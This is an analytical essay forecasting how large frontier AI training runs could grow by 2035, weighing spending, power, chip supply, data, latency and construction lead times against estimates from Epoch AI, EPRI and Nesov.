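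These dates are probably too late, because the cost of a run includes the hardware only for the time the run uses it. A system the size of Grok 4's costs $4–5 billion to build, about ten times the cost of the run. Someone has to raise that money in advance and hope to earn the rest back from other work. If $1 trillion is the most anyone could spend on a system, the largest affordable run costs about $100 billion. If the cost of a run grows 3.5× a year, it will reach that limit in the autumn of 2029.

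### What happens when budgets stop growing

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) starts by comparing the price and computing power of the systems behind successive frontier models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s, the leading models of 2024 used about 100,000 H100s, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of a frontier system would rise about 160-fold, or 3.55× a year. The price would rise 2.35× a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026.

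At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably couldn't happen unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop rising, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance, which he put at 1.4× a year. The 2028 system could train a model with about 5×10^28 FLOP, and its computing power would be about 2,000 times that of GPT-4's system. The next 2,000-fold increase would take much longer:

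log 2,000 ÷ log 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

That is how Nesov arrives at about 2050 for an increase that had previously taken six years.

A commenter replied that growth would fall only to about 1.56× a year, basing the estimate on the physical supply of compute instead of on spending. Over the next three years, performance per unit of chip area would grow 1.35× a year, chip production 1.65× and the share of chips used in the largest run 1.5×, which multiply to about 3.4×. Growth would then slow as the share stopped rising, with chip production growing 1.3× a year and hardware improving 1.2×, which gives 1.56×.

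The commenter suggested that part of the gap came from chipmakers' profit margins, which should shrink when demand cools. Nesov answered that this would happen only once and would save at most 2.8 of the 22 years. He found a comparison with the dot-com boom more persuasive. Its largest projects cost $19–26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could afford three to four times that every year. If AI budgets grow similarly, by about 1.1× a year, total growth is 1.1 × 1.4 ≈ 1.55× a year, and the second 2,000-fold rise arrives around 2045. Nesov expected a crash in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower base. All this assumes that AI doesn't transform the economy first, an assumption he did not particularly expect to hold.

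This disagreement hardly matters for 2035. Seven years of growth from 5×10^28 FLOP gives 5×10^29 at 1.4× a year and 1.1×10^30 at 1.56×. The date of the slowdown matters more. If budgets keep rising until 2030 instead of 2028, the 2035 run is about six times larger, even with the slower growth afterwards.

So far the buildout has kept up with Nesov's path. His figures for Abilene amount to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.5 million by November 2026. A $140 billion system also looks less extravagant than it did in early 2025, because investment has risen so much since.

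Another commenter argued that the slowdown could be worse because chip designers pay for research out of sales. If spending on chips levels off, price-performance may improve by less than 1.4× a year. Nesov agreed that this was possible but pointed out that the historical trend had continued through many changes in its causes. Nobody in the exchange had evidence on how strongly chip progress depends on spending, and after the slowdown almost all growth in compute depends on that progress.

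### Where the money stands in late 2026

Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers. Capital expenditure at five of them (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this was within 1% of its February projection, on a trend that leads to $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Financial analysts had been more cautious, but their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Epoch AI's broader estimate of all AI capital expenditure approaches $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP. That is four times Apollo's peak budget in today's terms, and Carey assumed that only a government could spend on this scale.

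The companies' capital expenditure is rising about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investing, is rising about 23%. If these trends continue, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported by The Decoder. Amazon was already close to that point by March 2026. Its free cash flow, what remains after capital expenditure, fell to $1.2 billion over the previous twelve months from about $26 billion a year before, even though its operating cash flow rose 30%.

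When spending exceeds cash flow, the companies can keep investing by raising money from outside. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, and FactSet (2026) describes all five turning to debt, new shares and large leases. All but Oracle also hold large cash reserves. But outside investors can change their minds faster than a company's own managers. If capital expenditure could grow only as fast as cash flow, growth in purchased computing power would fall from about 2.5× a year (1.7 × 1.49) to about 1.8× (1.23 × 1.49).

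Even the 2.5× rate would take an implausible amount of money to sustain for a decade. Growth of 70% a year would raise the five companies' capital expenditure from $770 billion in 2026 to $6.4 trillion in 2030, about 5% of world output, and to about $90 trillion in 2035. The estimates of 4×10^31 and 2×10^32 FLOP for the largest run in 2035, which assume the world's compute grows 2.5× every year until then, are therefore too high unless the economy is transformed. If capital expenditure only kept pace with the economy after 2030, both estimates would fall roughly tenfold.

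The AI labs' spending is growing faster than the hyperscalers'. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI's president, Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, while media reports put its 2025 cloud spending at $16 billion.

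These budgets can support the trend for now. If OpenAI again put 7% of its compute spending into final training runs, as it did in 2024, it would have $3.5 billion for them. If training costs grow 3.5× a year from Grok 4's, one run would cost about $2.6 billion by November 2026. But a company's total budget reaches any given ceiling long before the cost of one run does.

| Spending | Latest figure | Growth per year | Reaches $1 trillion a year, or for one run |
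|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, five hyperscalers | $770 billion (2026, projected) | 1.7× | 2027 |
| Anthropic's compute | nearly $40 billion a year (third quarter of 2026) | 4× | end of 2028 |
| OpenAI's compute | $50 billion (2026, planned) | 3× | early 2029 |
| Largest training run | $490 million (July 2025) | 3.5× | summer 2031 |

If laboratories can't spend more than $1 trillion a year on compute, training costs can keep growing 3.5× after early 2029 only if training takes a larger share of that spending.

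Analysts disagree about whether financing is already a constraint. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the largest laboratories' plans cost far more than their profits. One reason is that the laboratories mostly rent their computing capacity. Under a deal described in Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), Anthropic will pay Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts. Building that much would cost about $190 billion up front, at Epoch AI's typical figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. Some of Anthropic's money also comes from Amazon, which is investing $5 billion in the company, with an option for up to $20 billion more.

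The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of data center demand by 2030, at a total cost of nearly $7 trillion. Even if the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure grew only 23% a year from 2026, it would total about $6 trillion by the end of 2030. The two views mostly concern different years. Money doesn't seem to limit the largest run in 2026, but it could easily become the limit by 2030.

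### Whether revenue or faster growth could lift the ceiling

Any fixed ceiling on spending could prove too low if AI pays for its own expansion. Anthropic now spends $20 billion on compute in about six months, which is the amount Carey gave as the limit for a private company. Anthropic's annualized revenue, its current revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. That was well above its compute spending of about $6 billion a quarter. Such figures give investors good reason to fund larger systems.

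But the size of the economy limits revenue too. If Anthropic's revenue grew 3.5× a year from $45 billion, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2028 and exceed today's gross world product in 2032. Growth usually slows well before that point. Early in 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4× a year. Anthropic's had grown 10× a year since it first passed $1 billion, but 7× a year since July 2025. Anthropic's revenue then surged, which shows that such a slowdown can reverse for a while.

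How far revenue can rise depends on what AI systems can do. Nesov estimates, judging by today's technology giants, that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world would bring in about $100 billion a year. That would support roughly one $200 billion project every two years. A system that could replace much human labor would compete for a share of the tens of trillions of dollars paid in wages, and could pay for a $1 trillion system. Forecasters who disagree about AI capability will therefore disagree about how large a training budget is affordable, even if they accept the same financial data.

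Faster economic growth would only briefly delay when training costs become too high. Suppose the most anyone will spend on one run is 1% of gross world product, which is about $1.1 trillion today. If the economy grows 3% a year, costs that rise 3.5× a year will reach this limit in late 2031. If the economy instead grew 30% a year from now on, faster than it ever has, costs would reach the limit in the spring of 2033. For costs never to reach it, the economy would also have to grow 3.5× a year.

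Faster economic growth helps more after spending reaches the limit, because spending can then grow with the economy. By 2035, 1% of gross world product would be about ten times larger with 30% annual growth than with 3%, and would buy a training run of about 8×10^32 FLOP instead of 8×10^31. Even with 30% growth, the largest run would be about a sixth of the size it would reach if training compute grew 5× a year.

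## Checking power, chips, data and building time

Shortages of chips or electricity could limit training compute however much money developers have. In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could physically keep growing 4× a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and latency (the unavoidable delays inside a run) would each allow. It concluded that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade, leaving aside whether anyone would pay for it. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's and 400 times as much as Grok 4's.

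### Power

To work out how much power the run would need, Epoch AI scaled up Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. An H100 draws 700 watts, but its share of the servers, networking and cooling brings the total to about 1,700 watts, so Meta's cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2×10^29 FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. By 2030, Epoch expected chips to do four times as much work per watt, 8-bit arithmetic to double that again, and runs to last three times as long:

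27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

That is roughly the output of six nuclear reactors. A single site could probably supply 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) by 2030, enough for a training run of 1×10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP. The top of that range requires a very long run, because a 5 GW site could perform only about 7×10^28 FLOP in 100 days.

A developer could get more power by splitting a run across several sites. US data centers of all kinds had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024. With growth of 15% a year, they would have 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would take about 60 GW of it, leaving 30 GW. Epoch assumed that the largest AI company would have a third of this and could put 80% of its share into one run:

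30 GW × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 8 GW

Allowing for uncertainty, it estimated 2 to 45 GW, enough for 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 FLOP. The range is wide partly because the 30 GW is the difference between two much larger forecasts. If total capacity grew 20% a year instead of 15%, the amount left for AI would double.

The data centers have to combine their weight adjustments after every batch of training examples, but the distance between them adds little delay. On an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber around the United States, the delay would be about 0.11 seconds per batch, which would still allow a run of 6×10^31 FLOP in 300 days. The capacity of the links is a tighter limit, at 3×10^29 to 2×10^31 FLOP, but laying more fiber is cheap compared with buying the chips.

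New power plants are affordable too. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 powering the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips, even if developers had to pay for the plants. The delays come from the grid, where new transmission lines take about ten years, new plants wait five years on average for a connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Epoch therefore conservatively assumed that supply would not grow faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting.

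### Chips

Advanced packaging joins a processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory to make an AI chip. In 2024, packaging and memory limited how many chips the industry could make. Processors were not scarce. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, needed only about 5% of its capacity on the relevant production lines for the 2 million H100s expected that year.

Epoch AI projected that AI chip production would grow 30% to 100% a year and that performance per chip would improve 44% a year. It assumed that one developer would hold 10% to 40% of the world's AI chips, use about 80% of them for training, and run them for two to nine months. In the median case, a single run would use 100 million H100-equivalents and reach 9×10^29 FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 FLOP.

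### Data

The data limit depends on how much text a large model needs. According to the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a developer gets the best model for its compute by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting this into the usual formula for training compute gives

training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The largest known datasets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion, which would support a training run of 0.3 × (5×10^14)² ≈ 8×10^28 FLOP. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP needs about 820 trillion tokens, so it would have to repeat some text or use other data.

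Images and video could supply much of the rest. The internet holds perhaps 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second is worth 22 tokens of text, they add about 400 trillion tokens. That rate is little more than a guess, and Epoch considered anything from 2 to 290 tokens plausible. It estimated a total of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens. Since compute rises with the square of the data, the corresponding range is 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 FLOP, by far the widest of the four.

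The estimate leaves out synthetic data. Epoch thought synthetic data could greatly extend the supply, but that generating it might take as much compute as training. The growth of reinforcement learning has since made the data limit less of a concern, because a model that learns from its own attempts at tasks doesn't use up web data, and the Chinchilla rule applies only to pre-training.

### Latency

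A network processes each batch of examples layer by layer, forwards and then backwards, and must finish one batch before starting the next. Adding chips speeds up the arithmetic in each layer, but every step still takes a minimum time to start and to pass its results between chips.

Epoch AI counted eight steps per layer, each with a delay of at least 13.7 microseconds within a single server, for a total of about 110 microseconds per layer. Larger batches make this delay occur fewer times, but beyond a certain size the model learns little from the extra examples. With batches of 60 million tokens, rumored to be GPT-4's maximum, the largest model a developer could train in nine months would have about 700 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 230 million batches, at a tenth of a second each, and 6×10^31 FLOP.

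A run that large would need far more chips than fit in one server. Sending results between servers raises the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer and lowers the limit to 7×10^30 FLOP. If larger models can learn from larger batches, which is plausible but unproven, the limit rises again. Epoch's final range was 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 FLOP.

### The lowest limit sets the answer

| Limit | Main input | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Middle of the range |
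|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW for one run | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 | 2×10^29 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 | 7×10^29 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 | 3×10^30 |
| Latency | 290–440 microseconds per layer | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 | 2×10^31 |

A run has to stay within all four limits, so the lowest one determines how large it can be. The last column gives the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. Power has the lowest middle value, which matches Epoch's headline figure of 2×10^29.

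"Likely feasible" is a generous summary of these ranges. Each is an 80% interval, so the odds that power supply allows a 2×10^29 FLOP run are only about even. If the four limits were independent, the chance that all of them allow such a run would be about one in three. Epoch AI assumed that power and chip supply tend to grow together, which raises the combined odds, but not above the odds for power alone. However, Epoch chose cautious inputs, and power supply has since grown faster than it assumed.

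The 2024 projection started from Llama 3.1 405B and grew 4.1× a year, but Grok 4 used about three times as much compute as it projected. If training compute grows 5× a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach 2×10^29 FLOP in spring 2029 and 3.5×10^30 FLOP by the end of 2030, which is more than the top of the power range allows. Growth of only 3× a year from Grok 4 would reach 2×10^29 FLOP at the end of 2030. The 2024 report therefore can't support a claim that 5× growth will last until 2030, unless its limits were too low.

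### Testing the power limit

So far, the power limit does look too low. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, forecast that US AI data centers would have more than 50 GW by 2030, up from the 30 GW assumed a year earlier. With the same shares as before, the largest run could then draw 13 GW instead of 8.

Construction has also been fast. The 2024 assumptions imply about 9.5 GW of AI capacity in North America by the end of 2026. Epoch AI now tracks 99 sites worldwide with a combined 20.4 GW including cooling, and many AI data centers aren't on its list. Quartz (2026) reports about 7 GW of planned capacity for OpenAI's Stargate program alone, toward a target of 10 GW. OpenAI's plan for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts, about what Epoch had expected the largest company to have in 2030. The OpenAI figures are plans, though, and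 the grid delays still apply. xAI had to run its first Colossus data center in Memphis partly on gas generators while it waited for more power from the grid.

Better chips also reduce the power a training run needs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 MW in November 2026, not counting cooling. That is about 630 watts for each of its 1.5 million H100-equivalents, less than half of what an H100 and its share of the server need. With chips no better than these, an 8.6-month run of 2×10^29 FLOP would take about 11 million H100-equivalents and 9 GW. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, the same run would need less than 4 GW by late 2029.

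EPRI's best-known forecast is that the largest training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. It comes from dividing one growth rate by two others:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

EPRI assumed that compute grows 4.2× a year, efficiency 1.33× to 1.52×, and the length of runs 1.1× to 1.2×. Under these assumptions, power demand grows 2.2× to 2.9× a year from about 100 MW in early 2025. The forecast estimates how much electricity developers would want if compute keeps growing at this rate, so it isn't evidence that this growth will continue. Epoch AI, summarizing the forecast, cautions that supplying this much power may not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end. EPRI expects 4× growth in compute to slow "almost certainly by the 2030s" unless AI drastically transforms the economy.

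*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) extrapolated from the machines instead of the training runs. It used data on 500 AI supercomputers and found that the number of chips in the leading systems grew 1.6× a year, while hardware cost grew 1.9× and power needs grew about 2×. If these trends continued from Colossus, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW. Pilz and colleagues thought the industry could probably manage the chips and the cost, but that supplying 9 GW to one site would run into severe problems with permits and equipment. They therefore expected companies to spread their training runs over several sites.

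Such a system could do about 4×10^29 FLOP in 8.6 months using 8-bit arithmetic, which is close to Epoch's 2×10^29. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because three of the four authors were affiliated with Epoch AI and the projections share much of their data.

The early data are ahead of this projection. Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading system would have 500,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site already had 760,000 at the end of May. They also projected that the leading system would need 1 GW in June 2027. Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, passed that level by November 2026, though its chips may not all work as one system. Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The power limit may still stop growth before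 2030, but the largest sites show no sign of it yet.

### Testing the chip limit

Chip production has stayed within the range that Epoch AI projected. If the number of processors grows 30% to 100% a year and their performance improves 44% a year, annual sales of computing power grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. The actual rate since 2024 has been about 2.5×.

Memory is the part of the supply chain most likely to lower that rate. By 2024, manufacturers had sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they would make until 2026. Much of the growth in output came from converting production lines for ordinary memory, which can't go on indefinitely. One analyst firm expected output of high-bandwidth memory to grow 45% a year until 2028. If the number of processors could grow no faster than that, the computing power sold would grow about 2.1× a year (1.45 × 1.44).

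Even this would be enough for Epoch's median case, which needs about 385 million H100-equivalents worldwide because one run gets about 26% of them. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. The stock will pass 385 million in late 2029 if it grows 2.1× a year, or in early 2029 if it grows 2.5× a year.

No known training run has come close to the limit set by chip supply. By Epoch's method, the H100s shipped in 2024 could have supported a run of 6×10^27 FLOP. Almost two years later, the largest known run had used a twelfth of that. Using the chip limit as a forecast would have produced an error larger than the entire uncertainty about Grok 4's training compute.

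### Beyond 2030

The 2024 report stops at 2030, halfway through the ten-year forecast to 2035. Many of its inputs, such as utilities' expansion plans and announced chip factories, don't extend past that year. But the same arithmetic shows what the 2035 scenarios would require. The table assumes an 8.6-month training run at 40% of peak speed, on chips that start at Colossus 2's efficiency and become 40% more efficient each year.

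| Scenario for the largest run in 2035 | FLOP | Power needed | Pre-training tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 5× a year | 5×10^33 | 13,000 GW | 130 quadrillion |
| World's compute grows 2.5× a year, one run takes a quarter of it | 2×10^32 | 500 GW | 26 quadrillion |
| World's compute grows 2.5× a year, one run takes a twentieth of it | 4×10^31 | 100 GW | 12 quadrillion |
| Growth of 2.5× a year from Grok 4 | 5×10^30 | 13 GW | 4 quadrillion |

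US generating capacity is about 1,300 GW, so continuing the 5× trend would take ten times as much power as the country can generate. It would also need six times as much data as the top of Epoch's range and exceed the latency limit 50-fold. Reinforcement learning could get around the data limit, and new network designs might raise the latency limit, but neither would provide the extra power.

In the two middle rows, the world's AI chips together need about 2,000 GW, or 1.5 times total US capacity. The power needed for the world's compute to grow 2.5× a year until 2035 is therefore about as implausible as the money needed. A single run drawing 45 GW in 2035, the most that Epoch thought possible for 2030, would reach about 2×10^31 FLOP.

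### Longer waits for larger projects

Even if enough supply is possible, it may take too long to build. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that such delays would soon slow compute growth. Nobody knows how much revenue a far larger system would bring in, so investors prefer to increase spending perhaps tenfold at a time and see what each step earns. The lead time, from planning a project to deploying the resulting model, gets longer with each step.

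| Main constraint | A laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

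From this, Epoch estimated that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. It valued OpenAI's stock of compute at over $15 billion, growing 2.2× a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch expected longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

The stated rule of one extra year per order of magnitude gives a much shorter delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude, which takes 5.3 years at 2.2× a year, ending in early 2031. The rule moves that date only to late 2032. Epoch AI says that the delays accumulate. If the first tenfold step takes one year longer than it would today and the next takes two years longer, the date moves to around the start of 2034, closer to 2035. But delays accumulate this way only if companies finish each project and see its results before starting the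 next, which they don't seem to do. In spring 2026, when OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene was only partly complete, Epoch AI's list included seven other Stargate sites with no chips running yet.

The article is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. Near the end, it says lead times might rise by 4 months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", although its main estimate is a year.

The basic argument survives these problems, and its effect on the growth rate is easy to calculate:

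years per tenfold increase = 1 ÷ log(growth factor) + added lead time

| Growth per year with constant lead times | With 4 months added per tenfold | With 1 year added per tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2× | 2.0× | 1.8× |
| 3× | 2.6× | 2.1× |
| 4× | 3.2× | 2.4× |
| 5× | 3.7× | 2.6× |

Longer lead times slow fast growth most, because an extra year matters more when a tenfold increase would otherwise take 17 months. They may not affect training runs immediately. In September 2025, Epoch AI thought training compute could keep growing 5× a year for another one or two years, as laboratories gave a larger share of their chips to training. If 5× annual growth lasted from Grok 4 until mid-2027 and 2.6× annual growth followed, the largest run in 2035 would use about 2.5×10^31 FLOP.

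### How fast companies have built

The best-known counterexample is Colossus, which xAI built in 122 days. Epoch AI acknowledges it but considers one to two years more typical for a project of that size.

Colossus 2 is a stronger counterexample because it is a very large data center, a class for which Epoch's table gives two to three years. Epoch AI's records show the site with no computing power in February 2025, when they begin, and with 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2026, less than 21 months later. The schedule for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana has also moved up. In 2025, Epoch expected it to be ready in late 2029 or 2030, but the newer list shows it reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

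Other projects fit the table better. Construction at Abilene began in 2024, with a target of 1.2 GW in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the site had 824 MW of computing equipment in November 2026, which comes to 1.0 to 1.2 GW with cooling and other overhead. The build therefore took about two years and was roughly on schedule. A few companies can build faster than the table suggests, so for data centers, 4 months per tenfold increase looks more realistic than a year. None of these examples covers chip factories, which have the longest lead times.

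The assumed growth rate of 2.2× has also turned out too low. Epoch AI got it by comparing OpenAI's compute spending of about $6 billion in mid-2024 with $13 billion in mid-2025. OpenAI's spending has since grown about 3× a year, and its computing power quadrupled in 2025, partly because each dollar bought more. If spending grows 3× a year, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in mid-2029, or in spring 2031 if each tenfold increase adds a year. The faster growth has thus offset nearly all of the delay from that rule. The slowdown that Epoch predicted for "soon" was not visible in OpenAI's spending by late 2026, but a limit set by building times of two to five years would probably not show up within a year.

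### Construction as a forecast

Long lead times also help forecasters, because outsiders can see data centers from above well before they open. Most of those opening in early 2028 will be under construction by late 2026. Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then uses satellite images and permits to estimate their size.

The seven-month doubling in the largest site's computing power equals growth of 3.3× a year, but the sites under construction imply slower growth. If Colossus 2's 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026 give way to Hyperion's 3.7 million in January 2028, the record will have grown at only about 2.2× a year:

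(3.7 ÷ 1.5)^(12 ÷ 14) ≈ 2.2

Epoch AI nevertheless describes late 2027 and early 2028 as a return to the trend, because it uses a different baseline. Its fitted line, which starts in 2024, reaches about 5.3 million by January 2028. Hyperion would be 30% below that line, close to the bottom of the 90% prediction interval. The trend is also uncertain. When Epoch varied its ten data points within their likely errors, the fitted growth rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year. The planned sites are therefore only mild evidence of a slowdown.

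These sites are better evidence of how large training runs can be. In 100 days at 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could already complete a run of 1×10^28 FLOP, 20 times the size of Grok 4's. Hyperion could complete 2.5×10^28 in 100 days from January 2028, or 6.6×10^28 in 8.6 months. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would reach about 9×10^28 by September 2028, when the longer run would finish. So a developer that gave its largest site entirely to one run for most of a year would fall only slightly behind the trend, and one that linked several sites could stay on it. Physical supply is unlikely to end 5× growth before 2028, but sustaining that growth will leave developers a shrinking share of their chips for other uses.

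A list like this can miss many sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a first version that covered 13 sites, all in the United States, and about 15% of the world's AI computing power. By September 2026 the list had grown to 86 sites and an estimated 44%. Epoch looks for the largest sites first, so it has probably found most of the record holders, but it thinks it may have missed a large site outside the United States. For the leading sites, its dates can easily be off by three months and its estimates of computing power by 30%. Epoch also thinks planned sites are more likely to finish late than early.

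The list counts buildings, which may not correspond to training runs, because a company can divide one site among many customers or connect several sites for a single run. The list is also less informative about later years. At the pace of Colossus 2, a company could start building in December 2026 at a site that doesn't yet appear on any satellite image and hold the record by the autumn of 2028.

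## Putting a probability on the end of the trend

Growth can end well before it reaches any limit, as the trend OpenAI described in 2018 did. To estimate the chance of an earlier end, forecasters start with a prior, a probability based on how long similar trends have lasted, and adjust it for what they know about the current trend.

### Two rough priors

In 2024, Epoch AI compared training compute with three fast expansions. Mobile phone adoption grew 2× a year from 1980 to 1987, installed solar capacity 1.5× a year from 2001 to 2010, and human genome sequencing 3.3× a year from 2008 to 2015. These rates lasted seven to nine years. If the current growth in training compute began in 2020 and lasts as long, it will end between 2027 and 2029. If it began in 2010, it has already lasted longer than all three.

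This comparison is weak evidence. Epoch chose these windows because growth peaked in them, so each one ends where growth slowed. Other cases would give a different answer. For example, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law for almost six decades before 2010. Years may also be the wrong unit for comparing these trends. Over those windows, mobile phone adoption grew 128-fold, solar capacity 38-fold and genome sequencing about 4,300-fold, whereas ten more years of 5× annual growth would multiply training compute almost ten-million-fold.

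The second prior needs no comparison cases. In 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long something will last from its age alone. Suppose the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in a trend's lifetime. The share of that lifetime already past is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A trend that is n years old lasts at least m more years if that share is below n ÷ (n + m), so

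probability of lasting m more years = n ÷ (n + m)

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | One more year | Four more years | Ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (deep learning) | 16 years | 94% | 80% | 62% |
| 2018 (slowdown at the frontier) | 8 years | 89% | 67% | 44% |
| 2020 (start of Epoch's current trend) | 6 years | 86% | 60% | 38% |

The rule is sensitive to the analyst's choice of start date. It also assumes that people ask about a trend at a random moment, but they tend to ask once it has become famous or looks shaky. Above all, it ignores everything else known about the trend. Ten more years of 5× annual growth would raise the cost of one run to about the world's annual output, so even 38% is far too high.

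Gott's rule is more useful for the next year or two, before the known limits take effect. Counting the trend from 2020, the rule gives a 14% chance that it ends within a year for any reason, including ones nobody has thought of.

### The 2022 reversion-date model

In a 2022 post for Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla made the most explicit attempt to assign probabilities to the end of the trend. They assumed that training compute, then doubling about every six months, would eventually fall back to doubling about every 20 months. They treated the date of this change, which they called the reversion date, as uncertain.

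To estimate it, they repeated Carey's affordability calculation with newer data and got three scenarios. The table shows these with the growth rates calculated from the model's equations, using doubling times of 6 and 20 months.

| Scenario | Time for computing to become ten times cheaper | Extra years from specialized chips | Reversion date | Weight | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2035 |
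|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | almost none | about 2030 | 0.75 | 3.6× | 2.4× | 1.8× |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 3 | about 2034 | 0.20 | 3.8× | 3.0× | 2.3× |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | about 2040 | 0.05 | 3.9× | 3.4× | 2.9× |

The weights were the team's best guesses. Each scenario was a spread of dates around the one shown, and the prior combined the three spreads using these weights. The average reversion date was about 2031.

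The weight on the bearish scenario now looks too high. In that scenario, price-performance improves by only 1.2× a year, compared with 1.4× in the middle scenario and 1.8× in the bullish one. The measured rate since 2023 is 1.49× a year.

The model doesn't switch abruptly from fast to slow growth. It blends the two rates, giving the fast one a weight w that shrinks over time:

growth rate = (fast rate)^w × (slow rate)^(1 − w)

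w = exp(−(t − 2022)² ÷ (2 × (R − 2022)²))

Here t is the year and R is the reversion date. In 2022 w is 1, so growth is entirely at the fast rate, and w then falls towards 0 along one side of a bell curve. Blending the rates this way is the same as blending the doubling times, so the doubling time in months is 6^w × 20^(1 − w).

The post says that w equals one half at the reversion date. But when t equals R, the formula reduces to

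w = exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.61

The weight reaches one half only after 1.18 times as long as it takes to reach the reversion date, so a reversion date of 2030 puts the halfway point in mid-2031. The mistake is small in practice, because compute at the reversion date grows 2.4× a year under the formula, compared with 2.1× if the weight were one half.

The team then simulated 10,000 paths. For each path, they drew a reversion date from the prior and re-estimated the growth rates from a random resample of the historical models. The pre-2010 data were too sparse to estimate the slow rate well, so they averaged the fitted rate with the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time.

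| Year | Median largest run (FLOP) | Interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^25.90, or 8×10^25 | 2×10^25 to 1.4×10^26 |
| 2030 | 10^28.67, or 5×10^28 | 5×10^26 to 3×10^29 |
| 2040 | 10^32.42, or 3×10^32 | 2×10^29 to 5×10^34 |

These medians are higher than the equations imply. With doubling times of 6 and 20 months, the bearish scenario adds about 2.3 orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2030, and the middle scenario adds about 2.7. The published median adds 2.8, even though the bearish scenario has three quarters of the weight. In the 2050s the median still doubles about every 13 months, so it never returns to the 20-month pace the model is named for.

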